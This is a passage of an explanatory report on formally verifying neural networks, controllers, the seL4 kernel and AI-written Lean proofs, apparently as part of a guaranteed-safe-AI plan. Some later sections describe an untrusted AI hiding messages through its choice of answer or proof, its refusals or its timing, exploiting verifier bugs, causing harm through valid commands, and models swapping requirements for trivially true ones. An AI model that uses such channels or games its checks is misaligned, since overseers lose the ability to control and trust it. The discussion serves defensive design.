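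A more thorough remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require a checkable proof with every claim that a property holds. For the valve, the proof would specify a split on the first ReLU and a slope of ½ for the second, and a checker would only have to redo the arithmetic. Proofs for hard instances could be very long, but proofs become more necessary as AI systems write verifiers that nobody has read line by line.

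### From a hundred neurons to a million

One 2023 claim is that neural network verification had grown from a hundred neurons to a million. As a statement about size, this is reasonable and even modest. The collision-avoidance networks of 2017 had 300 ReLUs each, and VGGNet-16, a competition benchmark since 2022, has about 13.6 million.

Although the networks are large, the properties are narrow. For VGGNet-16, each property is that the network still labels a single photograph correctly when certain pixels change, ranging from one pixel to all of them. In a benchmark on indoor robots, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimeter. For the vision transformers, each color value may change by one step out of 255. A proof of this kind of property, known as local robustness, covers infinitely many images that look almost the same.

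Small input changes are easier to verify because most ReLUs can't switch between on and off. If the valve's sensor value stays between 0.6 and 1, both ReLUs are always on and the network computes the line 1 − *x*, so the verifier has no cases to split. A problem's difficulty depends mainly on how many ReLUs could be either on or off. A program called Relusplitter makes the same property harder to prove by rewriting a network to have more of these undecided ReLUs while still computing the same function.

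Properties that cover every possible state are closer to what Dalrymple's plan needs, but the networks in benchmarks for these properties are tiny. The certificate networks in the table have at most about 4,000 parameters. Another benchmark, whose network has 275 parameters, tests whether a controller always brings a small drone back to a stable state from a given region. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the 68 properties that hold in that benchmark.

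The text benchmark comes closer to language models. It tests whether a classifier recognizes, for example, that a user is asking a chatbot if it is human, however the user words the question. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters takes the list as input. The proofs cover only the classifier and leave out the language model, which is the hard part. Even so, 662 of the 1,080 properties were false.

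Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but their accuracy is limited. One 2026 benchmark uses image classifiers that its proposer trained with leading methods. One of them labels 57% of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for only 35% when each color value may change by up to 8 steps out of 255. For another classifier, 14% of proof attempts were unfinished after 1,000 seconds. In theory, almost any network has a close imitation that even the crudest range method can verify, but *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out that constructing it would probably take exponential time.

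Memory limits how large a network verifiers can handle in practice. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* explains that standard tools keep the network's weights and the coefficients of all the lines on a single GPU. If a verifier stored a full line for every ReLU in VGGNet-16's first layer, with one 4-byte coefficient per input, it would need 1.9 terabytes, while the largest GPU in the competition has 24 gigabytes. Verifiers can save memory by exploiting the regular structure of image networks, and the paper proposes spreading the work over several GPUs. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* divides the problem into a sequence of smaller ones that an existing verifier can handle.

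### Networks in a closed loop

VNN-COMP covers the verification of networks on their own, while a separate annual competition, part of the ARCH workshop, covers the closed loop of a network and the system it controls. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) presents results for four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025. It describes the event as friendly and doesn't rank the tools.

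The controllers and time spans are small:

| System | State variables | Controller | Time covered | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another that brakes | 6 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 5 seconds | 50 |
| Cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating weight | 4 | 3 hidden layers | 20 seconds | 20 |
| Simplified car that must reach a target | 4 | 1 hidden layer of 500 neurons | 10 seconds | 50 |

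For the first system, the tools try to prove that the cars keep a safe distance for five seconds after the front car starts to slow down. They do this by computing, for each moment, a set that contains every state the system could be in. If the set is larger than necessary at one step, the excess carries over to the next. If this excess widens the set by 10% at each decision, and nothing in the system shrinks it again, the set is 117 times as wide after 50 decisions. A policy acting ten times a second for a week would make about six million decisions.

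The starting sets also have to be narrow. The simplified car begins with each coordinate known to within 0.05, and its target region is 1.2 wide in one direction and 0.4 in the other. In return, a successful proof covers every case. The systems have no random noise, although the simplified car's acceleration can vary within a small known range.

Simulation plays only a supporting role. CORA first runs random simulations to look for violations. If it finds one, it repeats that run with sound set calculations, because ordinary simulations contain numerical errors. The tools also analyze slightly different systems, since immrax treats the controller as acting continuously, while the benchmarks have it act at fixed intervals.

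### Transformers and language models

Transformers are harder to bound than networks built only from ReLUs because their attention mechanism multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and because they usually rescale their internal values with divisions and square roots. The two vision transformers in VNN-COMP have only two or three layers, use a simpler form of rescaling, and label about 60% of images correctly. Another benchmark has networks of 500,000 to 68 million parameters that generate pictures of a road, and some of these networks contain a vision transformer. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the benchmark's 21 instances, but the networks have only five inputs.

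Verification can get further by using knowledge of how the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Jason Gross and colleagues, 2024) studied one-layer transformers trained to output the largest number in a list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, a verifier could prove a network's accuracy by running it on all 16.8 million lists. The researchers used what they had learned about the network's mechanism to prove lower bounds on accuracy with much less computation. They could find shorter proofs when they understood more of the mechanism.

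The main obstacle for Gross and colleagues was the part of the network that they could not explain. If 100 unexplained terms each shift the output by up to 0.01 and their signs are random, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.1. A proof has to allow for the worst case, a total of 1, and such allowances compound through the calculation. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of the typical case. That might allow proofs about larger networks, but the proofs would no longer rule out something hidden in the unexplained part. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which lists two later papers that use the method, treats it mainly as a way to judge how good an explanation of a network is.

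*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) starts from a much larger model, the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 small (roughly 124 million parameters). The task is to choose between a single and a double quotation mark to close a quotation. For 1,280 fixed prompts, Somani proved that a small circuit inside the model always makes the same choice as a simple written rule, and that the choice stays the same under any small change to the circuit's final internal values. Somani also proved that the choice ignores irrelevant differences between prompts and that each of the circuit's three connections is necessary. The checks took 67 seconds.

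These proofs are about a model that Somani rebuilt to make it verifiable. He changed the attention formula and the activation function, removed the rescaling, and replaced learned attention heads with short programs. The proofs cover only a circuit within the model, with everything outside it set to zero, so the full model could behave differently. They also assume exact arithmetic. For a fixed list of prompts, running the circuit is enough to check its choices, so the proof adds most where it covers infinitely many small changes. On a closely related task, choosing the right closing bracket, the circuit worked exactly only when it kept all 144 attention heads.

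In a model with 8,000 parameters, Somani replaced an attention head with a program. Ordinary retraining then restored the right answers by a route that bypassed the program, so verifying the program alone would have revealed little about how the model reached its answers. In the large model, he prevented new bypasses by freezing all parameters except those of the installed programs.

Verifiers may already have handled models larger than GPT-2. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a verifier for large language models, and Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal, ZonoGPT, for verifying large GPT models. For a single fixed prompt, some exact statements are easy to verify at any model size, because running the model gives the probability of every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Covering many prompts is difficult, because GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^47 prompts of just ten tokens.

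Deployed language models are far larger. Leading companies don't publish the sizes of their best models, but Kimi K2, an open model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 small.

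## Case studies of verified systems outside the laboratory

The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that α,β-CROWN handles easily in competition come from a real engineering project. Large commercial aircraft have to carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a coming collision. A newer system, ACAS X, has a version for drones, ACAS Xu, that advises the aircraft which way to turn. Engineers worked out the advice in advance by solving a partially observable Markov decision process and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Because that might be too much memory for certified aircraft hardware, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. Together they take up less than 3 megabytes.

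Every second, the system picks one of the 45 networks based on its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are at the same altitude. The network takes as input the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options: a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second), and "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

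### Facts about the networks

In 2017 Katz and colleagues used their verifier, Reluplex, to check ten properties of these networks. The results for seven of them were:

| Situation | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder directly ahead (two properties) | Never advises "clear of conflict" | True of all 42 networks checked |
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | True of 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
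| Similar to the previous case | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option | True of 1 network, false of 35 |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | Advises a strong right turn | True of the one network checked |
| Large vertical separation | Never advises a strong turn | No answer in time |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | Advises "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False |

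Katz and colleagues report that the 35 failures were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. The failure in the last row was a real disagreement with the lookup table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. The 41 proofs in the second row together took almost 110 hours. By 2026, α,β-CROWN could settle each such question in under two minutes.

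Each of these properties describes a single run of a single network. Katz and colleagues did not determine whether an aircraft that follows the advice over time avoids collisions.

### Collisions in the closed loop

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that a neural network version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, prevents collisions. They made the proof easier by assuming that the sensors are perfect, the drone follows all advice instantly and exactly, and the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed.

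They also rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, so that the number of cases was finite. Their program starts from every possible near-collision, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. It computes where they could have been one second earlier, runs the networks there to check whether their advice would have led to the near-collision, and then goes back another second. If the program reaches a point where no earlier positions could have led to the near-collision, that near-collision can't happen. If it gets back to positions beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet, or about 11.5 miles, it has found a flight that starts safely and ends in a near-collision.

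Within a minute, the program found flights in which the aircraft came too close. The aircraft still came too close when Bak and Tran replayed those flights with the original networks and no rounding.

In one case, a slow drone collides with the other aircraft even though the system orders a turn as soon as that aircraft comes into range. The 2017 proofs established that the networks respond to an aircraft straight ahead, but not that the response prevents a collision.

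In another case the drone is already moving away from the other aircraft's path, and the system turns it back into that path. Bak and Tran point out that a common measure of such systems compares the number of near-collisions with and without the system, so a system can score well and still cause some that would not otherwise have happened. A system that stays within a limit on added risk can also cause such near-collisions.

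A third case looks like an ordinary programming mistake. A few seconds before the collision, the advice changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the angle to the other aircraft passes from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but the network receives them as numbers at opposite ends of its range. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump causes the collision.

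Under narrower conditions, with the drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (roughly 680 to 820 miles per hour), the system with rounding is provably safe in the model. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. Another collision occurs at 964 feet per second. The proof doesn't apply to the original networks, but a manufacturer could install the rounding step in the aircraft as well, usually with only a small loss of performance, so that the proof would apply to the controller actually in use.

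Random testing would have missed much of this. Engineers had evaluated the system with 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of that size for aircraft that stay at the same altitude, and another hundred for aircraft whose altitudes converge. The same-altitude runs produced about 17 near-collisions per batch, while the converging-altitude runs produced only about seven across all 150 million encounters. The drone's highest speed in any same-altitude near-collision was 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a near-collision at 882. An agent that wanted to cause a collision could run the same kind of search.

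These networks were an early prototype, so the result doesn't mean that any system in service is unsafe. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) still cites the 2017 proofs as a sign that the method could verify real-world networks. The proofs are evidence that a verifier can establish facts about such networks, but safety also depends on how the aircraft moves and what the networks advise next.

### A generator in place of the camera

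Bak and Tran could try every combination of rounded inputs because there were so few inputs, but that is impossible for a camera. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studied a network that steers a Cessna 208B along a runway at 5 meters per second, using pictures from a camera on the right wing. The pictures came from a flight simulator, and software reduced each one to 8 by 16 gray pixels. Only two variables describe the aircraft's state, its distance from the center line and the angle of its nose. But the network's input is 128 pixel values, and nobody can write down which combinations of them look like a runway.

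The researchers therefore trained another network, a generator, to draw the pictures. Its inputs are the two state variables and two extra numbers, which represent details such as how much of a center-line dash is in view. They trained it on 10,000 simulator pictures of a 200-meter stretch of one runway. Connecting the generator to the steering network produces a single network with four inputs, which existing verifiers can handle. They divided the possible states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angle over every picture the generator could draw from states in that cell, and the equations of motion then gave the cells the aircraft could reach next.

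This produced a proof about the closed loop. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with its nose within 10 degrees of straight ahead, it reaches a small region near the center within 16 seconds and stays there. For some starting points near the edge with the nose pointing outward, the analysis could not rule out that the aircraft leaves the runway.

The guarantee holds for a real aircraft only if the generator can draw every picture the camera might take. To test this, the researchers calculated how far each training picture was from the closest picture the generator could draw. In the worst match, the edge line was at a slightly different angle. Another generator, which they trained differently and rejected, left out large parts of the center-line dashes.

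A network may respond differently to two pictures even when they closely match. Earlier researchers had found sequences of small disturbances to the pictures that could make a network steer the aircraft off the runway. The guarantee covers such pictures only if the generator can produce them. The test also used only training pictures, so it could not reveal problems with other weather or times of day, which the researchers left to future work.

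They also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs from between −1 and 1 to between −0.8 and 0.8, because the generator often drew flawed pictures near the limits. The change barely affected the match with the training pictures, so it was probably sensible. But leaving pictures out can only make a proof easier. People can read the equations for the aircraft's motion but not the generator, so nobody can check by reading it that the camera will never produce the omitted pictures. This puts the generator at level 1 on the world-model scale of Dalrymple and colleagues.

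### The seL4 kernel

Ordinary software is easier to verify in one respect, because its specification can describe what the program does inside the computer and leave out physical conditions such as runways and weather. The best-known example of verified software is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware, so any bug in it can cause almost unlimited damage. seL4's designers kept the kernel to about 10,000 lines of code.

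*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a machine-checked proof that the microkernel's C code behaves only as its specification allows. Further proofs show that, in a suitably configured system, one program can't read or change another's data without permission, and that the compiled kernel matches the C code. The proofs assume that the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written assembly code are correct, and they don't cover information leaked through the timing of events.

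Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took 20.5, including 9 spent on general tools and libraries. Together, this came to $362 per line of code, or about half a working day per line. Klein and colleagues estimated that writing and verifying a new kernel the same way would cost $127 per line. They cite an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a high level of security certification that provides less assurance than their proof. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines, nearly 50 for every line of the kernel.

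Verification found 144 defects in the C code, many of them simple typing errors. Student projects and an adaptation to another type of processor had uncovered 16 others before verification began in earnest.

Changes could take a lot of work to re-verify. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke properties that much of the proof relied on. This would be a serious problem for a learned policy, since retraining usually changes most of a network's weights at once.

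### Attacks on a helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 in vehicles through its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers first tried their tools on a small quadcopter. Boeing engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes attacks on the helicopter before and after it was rebuilt. In 2013, a "Red Team" of professional security testers gained enough control of the original helicopter to crash it or send it anywhere they liked. In February 2017, the rebuilt helicopter flew a mission near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board, while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems,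 but the helicopter completed its course and the pilot never touched the controls.

The Red Team had all the code and documentation. The engineers had also given it full control of the part of the computer that ran the camera, to simulate a successful earlier attack. The kernel confined the attackers to that part. The worst they could do from there was send false data to the mission software, which therefore had to check whatever it received.

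Much of the other software had no proof of correctness. Engineers wrote some of it in a language that rules out certain kinds of error, but the networking code was ordinary C. The argument from the kernel proofs to the security of the whole helicopter was informal. The design worked because the kernel could enforce the most important requirement, which was keeping the camera software away from the flight controls.

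In August 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON convention to attack the HACMS quadcopter, and they failed, as Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's developers, announced. Attackers had hijacked a conventional version through its camera and flown it back to their own base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*.

These are demanding tests of whether a kernel can keep intruders away from the controls. But an AI agent that flies a helicopter needs access to the controls to do its job. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that the HACMS protections stop malformed messages, but a drone is still vulnerable if the message rules allow a correctly formed one that does harm. An agent with a hidden aim could do all its damage through valid commands. The HACMS tests provide no evidence about that case, or about how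 well the system would resist an AI that searched for gaps far longer than a human team could.

DARPA (2025) reports that the tools have since reached parts of the US government and of the defense and commercial industries, although the programme's high-assurance autopilot did not come into wide use. None of these cases involves a learned controller in regular service with a formal guarantee, because the HACMS proofs cover conventional software, the ACAS Xu networks were a prototype, and the taxiing network steered a simulated aircraft.

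### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar are research systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers. All three have machine-checked proofs that the servers follow a protocol for keeping the copies consistent. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months searching them for bugs. They found none in the protocols and 16 elsewhere:

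| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A client could hide extra commands inside a single request |
| Specifications | 2 | One did not require servers to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, the tools reported that the program was correct |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code could make a server crash or hang. Many came from false assumptions about the network or the disk. Chapar, for instance, relied on the network never losing or duplicating a message. Verdi deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps would destroy data. One crash occurred in code generated from a verified program. The code ran out of memory when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a failure the proof didn't rule out because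 it didn't cover memory use.

Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the program so that it no longer filtered out duplicate requests. The program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness didn't cover duplicates. A user might still consider it a bug if a payment went through twice.

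The bug in IronFleet's tools was worse because it could make them approve any program. The downloadable version included incompatible files that crashed the prover. A checker that required a certificate would have rejected the programs, since a crashed prover doesn't produce one.

The proofs seem to have prevented bugs in the parts of the systems they covered. Four unverified systems of the same general kind had 12 protocol bugs reported in one year, though they were also much larger and had many more users. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a bug can survive in verified code only if the specification or the verifier has a matching flaw. They also cite a study of 11 compilers that found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof.

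None of this gives a failure rate for verified systems in general. Fonseca and colleagues studied only three prototypes and could not know how many bugs they had missed. A failure rate would also depend on who was using the system. Some of the bugs appear only after a rare event, such as a crash between two particular disk operations. A system might run for a long time before that happens by chance, but an agent looking for a way to break in could try to cause it deliberately.

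Defenders can search for such gaps too. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for the places where verified and unverified code meet, and these tests automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Since they designed the tests with these bugs in mind, the tests would probably catch a smaller share of the bugs in a new system.

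## Tests of AI systems that write proofs and specifications

Proving the seL4 kernel correct took 20.5 person-years. Dalrymple's plan requires proofs about much larger systems, so it depends on AI to write them. By late 2026, AI systems could complete nearly all the proofs in benchmarks of short programs, and they had settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They had a weaker record at writing formal statements that mean what people intended.

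### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language and checking them. It treats a proof that A implies B as a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. Suppose its library contains two such functions:

- *f* turns a proof that the valve is shut into a proof that nothing flows in.
- *g* turns a proof that nothing flows in into a proof that the tank can't overflow.

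Given a proof *x* that the valve is shut, *g*(*f*(*x*)) proves that the tank can't overflow. Lean would reject *f*(*g*(*x*)), because *g* takes a proof about the inflow and *x* is about the valve. A long proof may contain millions of steps, but Lean checks each one mechanically, in the same way.

Lean checks untrusted proofs with a small trusted component called the kernel (Freer and Subramanian, 2026, *Lean*). The kernel should reject any invalid proof, even if the AI system that wrote it guessed, made mistakes or tried to cheat. Lean also lists the axioms behind each proof, which reveals any gap that the prover filled with a placeholder.

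Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, because of an unrelated bug there.

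Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. An OpenAI system specialized in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. A false proof can get past several checkers only by exploiting a bug in each, as Kumar's did with two.

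A stronger defense is to verify the checker itself. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that Claude, under Joachim Breitner's close supervision, wrote a checker called con-leche and proved it consistent. The guarantee assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent and that the compiler works correctly. To guard against compiler bugs, Breitner also had AI translate the checker into another language. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unprompted, but Dalrymple's plan has to allow for an agent that does.

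### Proofs about programs

Proofs about programs often depend on an invariant, a fact that stays true each time the program repeats a step. Suppose a program reverses the digits of 123 by moving them one at a time:

(123, 0) → (12, 3) → (1, 32) → (0, 321)

The invariant is that finishing the job from any of these pairs gives 321. With the right invariant, the prover only has to check one general step instead of every possible number.

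*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine AI models on vericoding, which means writing a program from a formal specification, along with a proof that the program meets it. The models worked in Lean, Dafny and Verus. The Dafny and Verus verifiers find much of the proof automatically if the programmer supplies hints such as invariants.

*VeriContest* (2026) is a set of about a thousand programming-contest problems in Verus. When it came out in May, the best model proved 13.8% of the finished programs correct. In October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) translated the problems into Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems.

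| Date | Language | Task | Best single model | At least one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Dafny | Add proof hints to a program | 68% | not given |
| September 2025 | Dafny | Add proof hints to a program | 89% | 96% |
| September 2025 | Dafny | Write a program and its proof | 67.5% | 82% |
| September 2025 | Verus | Write a program and its proof | 31% | 44% |
| September 2025 | Lean | Write a program and its proof | 18% | 27% |
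| May 2026 | Verus | Prove a finished program | 14% | not given |
| October 2026 | Lean | Prove a finished program | 100% | not given |

The last two rows are not directly comparable because the models in May had one attempt, while Opus 5.5 could run Lean without limit and submit each proof up to 40 times, although it usually needed only one submission. But better models also account for much of the gain. When Serbanuta and colleagues ran the benchmark's own Verus test on the 50 problems with the longest published proofs, Opus 5.5 solved 49. On a sample of ten Lean theorems, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved eight at its lowest effort setting and all ten at every higher setting.

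The median proof by Opus 5.5 took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The whole run cost $1,792, about as much as verifying five lines of seL4, but contest programs are short and self-contained, so the comparison favors the AI. Compression software is closer to what people use every day. In a March talk, *Lean*, de Moura (2026) reported that a general-purpose AI had translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved the result correct for every possible input.

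### What "checked in Lean" means

AI systems also produced Lean proofs of major mathematical theorems in 2026, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. Some of these proofs are very long, such as Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines. The mathematician Anthropic asked to examine it didn't have enough computer memory to do so until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

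Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) proposes four questions to ask about any proof said to be checked in Lean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists them: does the Lean statement match the claim, does the code compile, does it use only the stated axioms, and does a second kernel accept it? Computers can answer the last three. Artificial Wasteland applied the questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own web pages. Six kernels accepted all the files, but 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

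Sometimes the Lean code covers only part of a result. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. In December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns spaces that resemble a sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean checked one counterexample, but the papers also state that there are infinitely many.

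A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a correct theorem with a wrong proof and asked it to write the same argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a valid proof that corrected the mistake without mentioning it. They also found an estimate in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work that needs four extra derivatives of a function in the written version but five in the Lean code.

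None of this makes the checked theorem less true, and Dalrymple's plan requires a true theorem rather than a readable explanation. But an engineer who reads the explanation and reuses the four-derivative estimate in another design would rely on something Lean never checked.

### When the statement is wrong

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what people intended. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right, in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3. It is false because these numbers include zero in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would notice this mistake because it makes the theorem impossible to prove.

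The more dangerous mistakes make a statement easier to prove. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately weakened Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The weakened version effectively requires only two primes whose sum minus the target is zero. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 + 3 − 20 = 0, and the pair 3 and 3 works for every even target from 6 up. All six kernels accepted the proof, though the pair's actual sum matched only one of 999,998 targets.

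A verified program can also fail because its specification omits a requirement. *AxDafny* (2026) tested an AI system that writes Dafny programs with proofs. On 100 problems of medium difficulty, the system produced 52 verified programs, but only six passed the original contest tests. Of the rest, 44 were too slow and two used too much memory. The proofs were valid, but the specifications set no limits on speed or memory.

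Models often make errors when they write the specifications themselves. The best model in *VeriContest* wrote 97.5% of the programs correctly from plain-language descriptions but only 57% of the specifications. It got the program, specification and proof all right 6.8% of the time. These figures date from May, and the models that later proved all the theorems might also write better specifications.

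Translating specifications between formal languages can also introduce errors. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small random sample of their successful results by hand. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that AI had translated badly, so roughly a quarter proved something other than what people had intended. Serbanuta and colleagues found no such errors in their translations, but for 178 of the 1,007 specifications they reviewed only a sample of 40.

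Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than Turing's halting problem. As with Rice's theorem, people can still settle particular cases, especially if they can ask whoever wrote a specification what it means.

### Testing a specification

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is correct, because nobody else knows what the user wants. But people can test a specification against examples before anyone writes the program. The specification should accept every correct answer and reject answers deliberately changed to be wrong.

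One of his examples is a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. A specification written by GPT-4 required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labeled it "strong". For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the right answer is 2, 3. Four spoiled answers give:

| Spoiled answer | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
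| 2, 4 | rejects | rejects |
| 2, 2 | rejects | rejects |
| 2 | accepts | rejects |
| empty list | accepts | rejects |

A program that always returns the empty list would satisfy the original specification, and an AI could prove that program correct. The corrected specification also requires every shared element to appear in the result. Lahiri reports that automated tests of this kind found three mislabeled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human reviewers had missed.

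Another approach is to ask the user about cases where plausible interpretations differ. A system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds an input for which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written programs they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

Both methods would help with the water clause. An AI could draft one version that allows 100 households to go without water each day and another that protects each household separately, then ask residents whether they would accept a month in which the same 100 households never have water. Their answer would show which version they want. But if no draft covers a particular poison, comparing the drafts won't reveal the omission. Spoiled examples have the same limit, because someone has to think of how things could go wrong. They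 are also easier to produce for lists than for a policy's possible effects on a town.

The person or system writing a proof should not be able to change the statement it proves. Bursuc and colleagues had to block models from replacing a requirement with one that is always true. A Lean tool called comparator checks that a submitted proof establishes exactly the statement that people wrote in advance in a trusted environment.

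### Specifications with one answer

Ammann suggested giving an AI only problems with exactly one correct answer, so that it can't hide a message in its choice of answer. Most specifications allow many answers, so Dalrymple, in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, proposed adding tiebreakers until only one best answer remains. In his example, an AI designs a protective mask. After the requirements on cost, weight and efficiency, people might add about 50 ranked criteria, such as having the smoothest possible shape. The AI would have to prove that no other design is as good, so it could not, for example, engrave a message on the mask.

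Suppose a waterworks has to run a pump for seven hours over three days, in whole hours and for at most four hours a day. There are 18 possible schedules:

| Rule added | Schedules left | Information the choice can carry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 4.2 bits |
| Make the busiest day as short as possible | 6 | 2.6 bits |
| Make the days as equal as possible | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Put the longest day first | 1 (3, 2, 2) | 0 bits |

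With all the rules in place, an AI that submits a valid answer has no influence over which schedule people get. This is an advantage over an ordinary specification, where a hostile AI can look for the most harmful answer that still passes.

The AI can still communicate in other ways. A theorem usually has many proofs, so the AI could hide a message in its choice of proof. The checker should read the proof inside the sealed system and release only the answer. The AI can also communicate by refusing to answer some questions. Over 20 questions, the pattern of answers and refusals can carry 20 bits. People could reduce this to one bit by discarding the whole batch if any answer is missing. The time the AI takes to answer can also carry information, unless the system releases answers on a fixed schedule.

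Neural networks need special rules because reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes in exact arithmetic. The order of 1,000 neurons can carry about 8,500 bits, or about a kilobyte of text. A rule for sorting the neurons would remove this freedom, but the training numbers leave other choices open, and the tiebreakers have to cover them all.

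A unique answer can still be unsafe. If the criteria for the mask omit toxicity, the best mask might be toxic, even though no AI intended it. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted to avoid the pressure to optimize by setting limits that an agent can fully meet, and asking for the best answer brings that pressure back. It is safer to set fixed limits for everything important and use tiebreakers only for harmless details.

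The proof is also harder to find because it must cover every possible alternative to the mask, whereas a proof that the mask meets its requirements covers only one design. A computer can list 18 pump schedules, but a mask can have infinitely many shapes. The benchmarks above test whether programs meet requirements, not whether an engineering design is better than every alternative.

### Which steps become easier

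Making proofs easier to produce helps most with the plan's ordinary software, such as proof checkers, shields and the sealed environment around an untrusted AI. This software has fairly clear specifications, and con-leche shows that AI can already do much of the work. Engineers would also be more willing to improve verified software such as seL4 if AI could redo the proofs in a few days.

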